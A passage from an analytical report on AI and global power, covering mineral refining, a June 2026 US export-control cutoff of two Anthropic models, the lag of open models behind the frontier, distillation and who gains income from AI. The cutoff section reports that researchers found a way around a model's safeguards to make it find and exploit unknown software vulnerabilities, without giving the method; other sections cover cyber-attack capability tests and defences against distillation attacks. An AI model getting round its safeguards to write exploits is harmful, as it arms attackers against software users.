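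How long China keeps this advantage depends on how quickly other countries can build refineries. Akimitsu finds that refining is more concentrated than reserves for every mineral with reported reserves. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of its graphite. It has 1.3% of cobalt reserves and refines 79% of the cobalt. Its position comes mostly from decades of investment, which other countries could in principle make too.

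Gallium should be the easiest to replace. It is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium. One study that Akimitsu cites estimates that existing bauxite and zinc processing could supply five times current production. Since 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

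Private companies have had good reason not to build such plants. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared, and a new producer has to expect Chinese competitors to cut their prices again. Akimitsu therefore recommends that governments guarantee a minimum price or promise to buy the output. This would add little to chipmakers' costs, since gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip.

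Rare earths are harder to replace. The usual alternative to a rare-earth magnet has about a tenth of the magnetic strength, and recyclers collect less than 5% of old magnets. New mines for critical minerals take four to five years to build even at a known deposit, and refineries can take longer. Trump's claim in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needs within ten months is therefore very hard to believe. NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reports the claim without evidence.

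Each country can therefore hurt the other, but not equally. Epoch AI traced chips through the two economies and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, such as a crisis over Taiwan. This partly answers Davidson's question about which side would lose more from a break in trade, but the estimate covers only semiconductors, so it doesn't settle what would happen if China also cut off rare earths.

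### The model cut-off of June 2026

Until June 2026, American export controls mainly covered chips and the machines that make them. Then the Commerce Department applied them to two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying system. Anthropic had made Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, available to the public, but let only selected organisations use Mythos 5, which lacked some of those safeguards.

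Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The workaround reportedly let users have the model find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. *Politico* reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

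On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone the same day. It kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government hadn't given detailed written support for its position.

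The government backed down in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Foreign customers had been without it for 18 days.

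On 26 June another developer announced a limited launch. Mayer Brown doesn't name the developer, but the date and terms match those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch. The company said it had shown the models to the government and, "at the government's request", was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step.

Accounts differ on how far the government ordered these limits. The company said the government had requested them, and an executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government. But two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a developer that refused, so the company was probably under considerable pressure to comply.

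### What the cut-off proved and what it cost

The episode showed that the American government can make a leading AI model unavailable in every country within a day, without passing a law or consulting an ally. Customers in Germany and Japan had no more say than those in China. The episode is stronger evidence of American leverage than the chip controls, which take years to have their full effect.

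It also showed how imprecise the control was, because Americans lost access even though the letter was about foreigners. To cut off only one country, a government would need the company to know where its users were and which citizenship they held, including users who reached the model through someone else's software. Companies may now build those checks. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find out which of their employees are foreign nationals and which of their tools call the affected models. If companies do build the checks, the next cut-off could be far more selective and therefore easier to use as a threat.

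The American government demanded nothing from any foreign state in June, so the episode doesn't show that it could use a model to win concessions abroad. Its stated concern was that hostile users would bypass the safeguards. It did win concessions from Anthropic, which agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release, to assign research teams to the government's concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of attacks on safeguards.

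Customers could also switch to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model, though switching meant a few days' work and some loss of quality. A longer cut-off that covered every American developer would be a much harsher test, and nobody has tried one. An order like this also could not have recalled a model whose parameters were already public, which is one reason cheaper and open models matter so much to the argument.

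Customers of every nationality lost a service they had built into their products. Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its investors now had to consider that the government could switch off its best products, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The United States also gave every foreign buyer a reason to keep an alternative ready, just as its chip controls had done for China. Nobody has yet measured how many buyers did so.

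The letter's legal basis may not last. The letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on those grounds. The letter also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, a view BIS had rejected in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014.

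An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If a court ruled that remote access isn't an export, the government would need new authority from Congress to issue a similar order, and the November rule on rented chips could also be challenged.

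## How far cheaper and open models trail the frontier

An order like the one in June can't reach a model that customers have already downloaded, so the power gained by controlling the frontier depends on how far behind the open models are. Losing access to the best model is a nuisance if open models trail by a few weeks, but a serious threat if they trail by years. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment call this gap the "frontier premium".

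The gap also affects how much American companies can earn. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that two Chinese open-weight models from mid-2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue past $65 billion. They describe a growing fear that models will become a commodity, which would wreck the leading developers' profit margins. Those developers would then have much less money to spend on the compute they use to build better models.

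### Measuring the lag in months

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open model's score on some test, finding the date when a closed model first reached that score, and counting the time since. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights (trained parameters) of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day and drops suddenly when somebody publishes a better open model, so any single figure depends on when the researcher measures it.

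Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI dealt with this by repeating the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Open models trailed by four months on average, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have a margin of error, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the underlying results. They count an open model as level with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This gives a lag of four months, after which nobody can be confident that the open model is worse. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag is six months, after which it is probably as good.

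### Longer lags on cyberattacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on two kinds of test:

- *Short tasks.* These 70 tasks range from ones that suit a beginner with some technical background to ones that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
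- *Long attacks.* The model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not led on cyber even when it was new.

AISI concludes that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. V4-Pro's result on the long attacks falls outside that range. AISI gives these attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, but they are closer to what a real attacker does.

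Later results suggest that the gap on cyber has stopped narrowing, although the tests differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models.

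### The 2.7% gap between the United States and China

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the gap between American and Chinese models as effectively closed, because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The Next Web (2026) gives the ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0.

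A percentage of such a rating means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged but shrink the gap to 1.6%. The difference in points is more useful. Arena's ratings work like those in chess, where a player who is d points ahead should win this share of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point difference means users should prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, so users should have preferred GPT-4 about 85% of the time or more. China has therefore closed most of the gap in what people notice in a short conversation. Arena is much less informative about work that takes hours.

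Chinese models and open models are also different groups. On the same leaderboard, Stanford HAI puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The best Chinese model was evidently closed.

### Whether the gap is closing

Open models caught up a good deal before 2025. On the machine-learning programming test used in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it took more than a year for Meta's open Llama model with 405 billion parameters to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 followed OpenAI's o1-preview by only four months, though it didn't fully match it. The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, since the same Llama model was just 71 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out.

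Since then the lag has gone up and down. Raschka gives 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one index and projected a lag of zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks (standard tests) had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

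Some people now expect the gap to widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could soon trail by nine months instead of three to six, because of the new limits on renting chips and on copying American models. Part of the evidence for this forecast is weak. The article cites a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models as a measure of general intelligence, but the figure appears to be Barry's, which covers only cyber. The measurements so far fit a lag of three to seven months, with no clear trend since 2024.

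Chinese companies still publish the best open models. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind the closed frontier, so by Raschka's measure it trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. Artificial Analysis tested the French company Mistral's new model, Mistral Large 4, in late October, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open models in December.

### Why the true gap may be wider

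Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. The leading closed developers also don't always release their best models.

Kimi K3 seems to be an example of the first problem. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, places it third on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test. The model came only tenth on the Vals Index, which is closer to practical work. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) added private test sets to its main index "to prevent gaming", and in late October Artificial Analysis (2026) moved most of the index to private data. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points, while Kimi K3.1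 Pro had 47.

A lag in months also measures only how long open models took to reach a level that closed models may since have far surpassed. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that Claude Fable 5 already had 60. On Epoch's own index, the gap averaged 8 points in the first five months of 2026, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

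Progress isn't smooth either. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months can't be used to predict how soon open models will make similar jumps. But AISI didn't optimise its setup for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

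### What a four-month lag means

The size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast capability is growing. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D):

| Lag | Capability doubles every seven months | Capability doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.4 |
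| 9 months | 2.4 | 4.8 |

One way to measure capability is by the length of the tasks a model can finish, counted in a skilled person's working time. If the leader is ahead by a factor of 2, its model can do a day's work when the follower's can do half a day's. This factor stays constant as long as the lag and the time it takes task length to double stay the same, so a runaway lead requires a longer lag or faster progress.

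How much power a twofold advantage gives a government depends on what people use the models for. RedMonk thinks most buyers need only a model that is good enough. It suggests the first closed models reached that level in November 2025 and open ones between April and July 2026. A company that uses AI to process invoices gains little from a better model after that.

Relative ability matters more in a contest between rivals. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before attackers everywhere get similar abilities without safeguards. A government whose agencies get the best model first can use those months for defence or attack. Control of the frontier therefore seems to give more power in espionage and war than in ordinary trade.

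### Copying a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

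The outputs most valuable to distillers are transcripts of the model's reasoning, written before it answers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic now restricts how this reasoning can move between accounts, uses a classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans or charges persistent offenders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

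Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this estimate, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic also accused Z.ai of distilling Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced its results, too soon to show whether the defences slow Chinese developers. Distillers can also turn to a less careful American company, so Anthropic wants other developers and the cloud platforms to adopt similar measures. It says it has turned away significant revenue, which some competitors may be unwilling to do.

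### Cheaper training, published methods and people

Even without distillation, a follower can train a similar model for less, because algorithms and chips have improved in the meantime. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch estimates that training K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computation as training GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of the saving may come from distillation.

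American chip controls are the obvious way to block this route, and they may be starting to work. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But a follower that needs a tenth as much computation as the leader can tolerate a fairly severe shortage.

Published research also helps followers, as it helped DeepSeek with R1. American companies can publish less, and they already hide much of their models' reasoning, but Chinese developers can still learn from one another's open models.

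Hiring spreads unwritten knowledge. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If so, other countries are keeping more of their researchers, although the figure doesn't show how many people take American methods home. Governments could enforce trade-secret law more strictly or restrict emigration, but Britain's ban on skilled emigration did not stop Samuel Slater from taking its cotton-spinning methods to the United States in 1789.

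### Price per token and price per task

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The price per token for a given level of ability has been falling, but people disagree about whether completing a task is getting cheaper, because models that reason at length or act as agents use far more tokens. If the price per token falls to a tenth and a task takes twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

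In AISI's tests, the cost gap between models depended on whether it was measured per token or per task. Attack runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a 71-fold difference. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, a 45-fold difference, which suggests that V4-Pro needed more tokens for the same work. GLM-5.2, by contrast, cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 per run but 40% as much per task.

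These comparisons leave out the tasks the cheaper model can't do reliably. If an attempt costs $0.28 but succeeds one time in twenty, each success costs $5.60, and someone also has to spend time checking the failures.

Closed American models can be cheap too. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task in July 2026. Within about a week, OpenAI, Meta and xAI offered closed models at $0.21 to $0.31. The most expensive model, Claude Fable 5, cost $2.75, nearly three times as much as Kimi K3, which scored within three points of it. Competition between American companies gives foreign customers low prices, as Davidson expected, but they remain subject to American orders like the one in June.

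### Running an open model

Even a free model needs chips to run on. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 2.4 terabytes at one byte each. Tom's Hardware lists 288 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's Rubin chip and 144 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so one copy of the model needs at least nine Rubin chips or seventeen of Huawei's. Serving many users at once takes far more chips. A version of Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters would fit on a good workstation, but it scores only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index.

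Most users of the large open models therefore rent computing power. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Since American companies own most of the world's AI chips, a customer who chooses Kimi to avoid depending on Anthropic may still depend on an American cloud. That dependence is weaker, however, because the customer can move the model to another provider.

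A country that relies on open models also needs developers to keep publishing them. Meta has moved from open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba offers its new large model, Qwen 4, only as a paid service. RedMonk finds that Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and that developers wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. It also reports that Beijing sees open models as a means of leading the world in AI by 2030 and supports their developers with state money, including a fund of about $8 billion. That goal gives the Chinese government a reason to keep supporting open releases, and the funding gives it some influence over the companies if it changes its mind.

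Washington could restrict Chinese models too. According to RedMonk, their share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose between many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. This overstates their share of the whole market, since the figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Later in July the White House raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were among 235 companies that signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

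If developers stopped publishing open models, the existing ones would still work but would soon be outdated. A model that starts four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind a year later. If capability doubles every seven months, the frontier model would be about five times as capable, and if it doubles every four months, sixteen times.

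## Which countries gain income from AI

Cheap and open models give people in most countries access to capable AI, but a country gains income from it only if its people use it for productive work and keep some of what that work earns. For AI to spread economic power among more countries, both must happen widely outside the rich ones. Rich countries now use AI more, and in the main forecasts they also gain more output from it.

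### Who uses AI

Microsoft regularly publishes estimates of how many people use generative AI in each country. It starts with usage data from its own products, then adjusts for how many people have computers and how much they rely on phones instead. Its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) describes the method.

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, up from 17.8% a quarter earlier, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Ireland, France and Norway were all just under 50%. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). It had ranked 24th at the end of 2025.

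Microsoft also compares the Global North, roughly the rich countries, with the Global South. Its late 2025 figures come from *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and its early 2026 figures come from Microsoft (2026).

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
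| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, which is true in percentage points, but the two groups have grown at almost the same proportional rate in 2026. The gap in points tends to widen midway through any technology's spread, even when the followers later catch up, so these three rows can't show whether the South is falling permanently behind.

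The poorest countries face the largest obstacles to using AI. Microsoft estimated in its *AI Diffusion Report* that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computer that AI requires. AI use drops sharply where GDP per head is below $20,000, and it is under 10% in some of the least developed countries. Malawi and Laos use less AI than their income and internet access would predict, because the models work badly in the languages people speak there. That part of the gap may close as models improve. Microsoft thinks better performance in Asian languages helped speed up adoption in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026.

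These figures are least reliable for China, the country that matters most to how many major economic powers there are. Microsoft has limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft also doesn't yet count some newer AI services, and that China's rate in particular should rise when it does.

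Accounts also differ on who counts as a user. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa* (2026) counts people who use AI for at least 90 minutes a month, while Infobae counts anyone who used an AI tool during the period. A person can meet either definition without producing anything. People in the South use AI relatively more for learning, and people in the North more for looking things up and asking for advice. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the work interactions Microsoft analysed automated a whole task.

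A country's AI adoption rate is a poor guide to how much income it gains from AI. When a French office worker pays for ChatGPT, France's adoption rate and an American company's revenue both go up. The worker's employer may gain much more than the subscription costs, but the adoption rate doesn't show whether it does.

### What the IMF expects AI to add to output

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a large IMF model of the world economy to estimate how much AI could add to each region's output over ten years. The paper assumes that AI raises productivity, the output a country gets from the same labour and capital, and uses the model to calculate the effects on investment, trade, prices and exchange rates.

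Three things determine how large the productivity gain is in each region:

- *exposure*, the share of jobs that involve many tasks AI can affect
- *preparedness*, an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation
- *access* to chips, data and AI technology.

The formula multiplies them and compares the result with a benchmark country:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

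With equal access to AI, low-income countries' productivity gain in services that countries don't usually trade, such as health care and education, would be about a third of America's. The ratio comes from multiplying preparedness by exposure to AI in these services, which gives 0.35 × 0.47 for low-income countries and 0.77 × 0.67 for the United States.

Economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity, so Cerutti and colleagues run the model with a low and a high assumption: a US productivity gain of 1.5% or 4.3% over ten years. The table shows how much larger each region's GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

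| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Low-income countries gain half as much as the United States, which is more than their productivity gains alone would produce. Trade probably passes some of the benefit on to them. China's gain is in the middle because it is well prepared for AI but does a lot of manufacturing, where AI matters less in the model. Cerutti and colleagues measure exposure by jobs, and they acknowledge that this could understate how much AI-driven robots would help Chinese factories.

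On these numbers, AI slightly strengthens the countries that are already rich but barely changes the balance of power. Applying the high case to the paper's regional shares of world GDP raises the American share by about 0.3 percentage points over a decade and lowers China's by about 0.1.

Even that small American gain might not show up at market exchange rates. In the model, AI makes American health care, education and other local services cheaper, which lowers American prices relative to foreign ones and modestly reduces the real value of the dollar. A fall of about 1.5% would cancel the 0.3-point gain.

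Cerutti and colleagues also test what would happen if export restrictions halved the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. Those countries' GDP gains would fall by about one percentage point on average, and America's gain would be more than three times that of low-income countries. Rich countries and China would be almost unaffected. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are in the affected groups, and all four now need American licences for advanced chips, although the licence rule is much milder than the scenario's restriction.

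In a more hopeful scenario, poorer countries become as prepared for AI as the best performer in their group. This narrows the gap but does not close it, because AI can still improve less of the work people do there.

The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) similarly warns that AI could reverse a long period of narrowing gaps between countries in Asia and the Pacific.

The IMF scenarios are a good guide if AI resembles earlier information technology. They assume AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual productivity growth even in the high case, about as much as information technology added in the United States from 1995 to 2006. They also leave out unemployment and the replacement of workers. They can't show what would happen if growth became several times faster.

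### A fixed delay at faster growth

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) covers that case with an adoption-lag model, in which poor countries receive the same boost as rich ones some years later. Unlike Sytsma's model, it doesn't require feedback that rewards the leader. Coefficient Giving, which published the paper, is a philanthropic funder that makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries.

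As with copying, a fixed delay costs the follower more when growth is faster. If the follower is ten years behind on the same path and both countries grow continuously at a rate g, the leader is richer by a factor of e^(10g):

| Growth rate | How many times richer the leader is |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 7.4 |

Coefficient Giving builds this into a standard model of automation. An economy consists of many tasks, and machines do a fraction f of them. With K standing for capital and L for labour, output is:

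Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

As f rises, output depends more on capital, which a country can keep adding to, and less on its limited number of workers, so growth speeds up. In the central scenario, f follows an S-shaped curve for 15 years, growth under full automation reaches 18% a year, and poor countries follow the same curve ten years late. After 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China is about one-fifth of what it would have been with no delay.

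A rough calculation gives the same answer. If AI raises annual growth from 2% to 18%, and a follower gets there ten years after the leader, the follower grows 16 percentage points slower for those ten years. The ratio of the leader's income to the follower's therefore rises by a factor of e^(10 × 0.16), or about 5, even though the follower is far richer than today after ten years of very fast growth of its own.

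The ten-year delay has some basis in history. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. They have taken longer to use new technologies intensively, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa. Coefficient Giving thinks AI that does productive work will spread more slowly than consumer gadgets, since it needs expensive machines, reliable power and managers able to reorganise a company around it. Borrowing also costs more in poor countries.

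Wages have the clearest effect on which countries gain. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000, the employer loses $48,000. In the model, the delay before automation becomes profitable in the poorer country is the number of times machine costs must halve, multiplied by how long each halving takes. If costs halve every three years, a country with a tenfold disadvantage is about ten years behind. Seattle's wages are 32 times Lilongwe's, which puts Lilongwe 15 years behind.

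The model has several weak points, most of which Coefficient Giving discusses:

- *Growth may not take off.* Most mainstream economists expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point. Even in a rapid-progress scenario, AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only about 5% a year in 2050. With 5% in place of 18%, the same ten-year delay makes the follower about 26% poorer, not 80%.
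- *Robots have to work.* If AI automates only office work, poor countries can specialise in physical goods and the argument loses most of its force, as Coefficient Giving concedes.
- *The model leaves out trade.* Faster growth in rich countries would raise demand for poorer countries' exports. Coefficient Giving expects this to help mainly with minerals, energy and tourism.
- *The delay could be longer or shorter.* AI might replace the chemical engineers that a Nigerian plant can't hire, which would speed up adoption. On the other hand, many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies. Mali's income was a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

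Whether the gap would last is also uncertain. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap remains. It closes if the boost is temporary, or if poor countries can copy ideas for free instead of buying machines. Coefficient Giving doubts that copying will be enough, because it expects most of the gains to come through expensive equipment. Davidson, by contrast, thinks it will be hard to keep ideas from spreading.

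Coefficient Giving counts China among the leaders and India among the followers, which matters for the number of poles. On the IMF figures used earlier, the American economy is at least five times as large as India's. If that gap widened fivefold, the American economy would be at least 25 times as large, and India could not become a new pole for a long time. But the estimated delay is an average for 5.4 billion people, and India's is probably shorter because it has many engineers. If India's delay were five years, the gap would widen 2.2-fold instead.

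### Who keeps the gain

Neither model tracks profits across borders. The IMF model has no foreign ownership, so a factory's owners always live in the country where it is located. This hides any difference between GDP and national income.

Suppose a plant produces goods worth 100. It pays 30 to a foreign company for AI services, 25 in profit to its foreign owners, and the remaining 45 to local workers and suppliers. The AI services are an import, so the plant adds 70 to the host country's GDP. It adds only 45 to national income because the profit also goes abroad. The table shows what changes that result.

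| Case | Host's GDP | Host's national income |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 70 | 45 |
| AI fee falls to 10 and the foreign owners keep the saving | 90 | 45 |
| Host taxes profit at 20% | 70 | 50 |
| Local investors own half the plant | 70 | 57.5 |
| All three changes together | 90 | 72 |

In the second row, competition between AI suppliers raises GDP by 20, but residents gain nothing. Cheaper AI helps them only if it leads to higher wages, lower prices, more tax revenue or a return on their own shares. In Davidson's example of a German factory, Germany gains from competition partly because Germans own the factory. The same fall in AI prices would help a country much less if foreigners owned its factories.

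Taxes are an unreliable source of income for the host country if one foreign group owns both the plant and the AI service. The group can raise the fee the plant pays for the service from 30 to 50, which turns most of the plant's taxable profit into a cost. With the 20% tax, the host's national income drops from 50 to 46 and its GDP drops from 70 to 50, although the plant makes the same goods. Governments can challenge such prices, but there is no obvious benchmark for what an AI service should cost a particular factory.

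Hosting the AI supplier's computers would also raise the country's GDP by much more than its national income, as with the foreign-owned data centre in the earlier example.

*Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft added 24 data centres on five continents in the three months to September 2026, and that its profit rose 32% to $36.6 billion. Its activity is spreading to more places, while the profit goes to the shareholders of one American company, some of whom live abroad. The profit comes from everything Microsoft sells, so it doesn't measure what AI earns.

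Other owners did worse over the same quarter. Alphabet's profit fell by 25%, and it spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in. Meta also reported negative cash flow. If the companies that build AI overspend, some of the gain goes to their customers and suppliers, which is what supporters of the redistribution argument expect from competition.

In one sign of that competition, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says the company aims to match frontier models within three to six months of their release at a fraction of the training cost, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Microsoft finance encore seul l'IA, mais n'exclut plus d'emprunter* (2026). Free Chinese models also reach poorer customers. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, The Decoder reports. An African company that uses a free model pays no licence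 fee abroad but may still pay a foreign cloud provider to run it.

### Services exporters and the return of work

India and the Philippines earn a lot of foreign income from software, back offices and call centres. They could lose some of that income while gaining from using AI at home.

Suppose a country does 100 units of office work for foreign clients at $1 each. AI then halves the price to $0.50, of which the exporter pays $0.10 to a foreign AI supplier. The country now keeps $0.40 per unit, so it needs to sell 250 units to earn the original $100. Demand could rise that much for software, since many companies want far more of it than they can afford. Such a large increase seems much less likely for answering customers' complaints.

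A client in a rich country could also stop buying the service from abroad and run the AI itself. The work would then return to the rich country without creating a job there. The exporter would lose its revenue, and the rich country's imports would fall.
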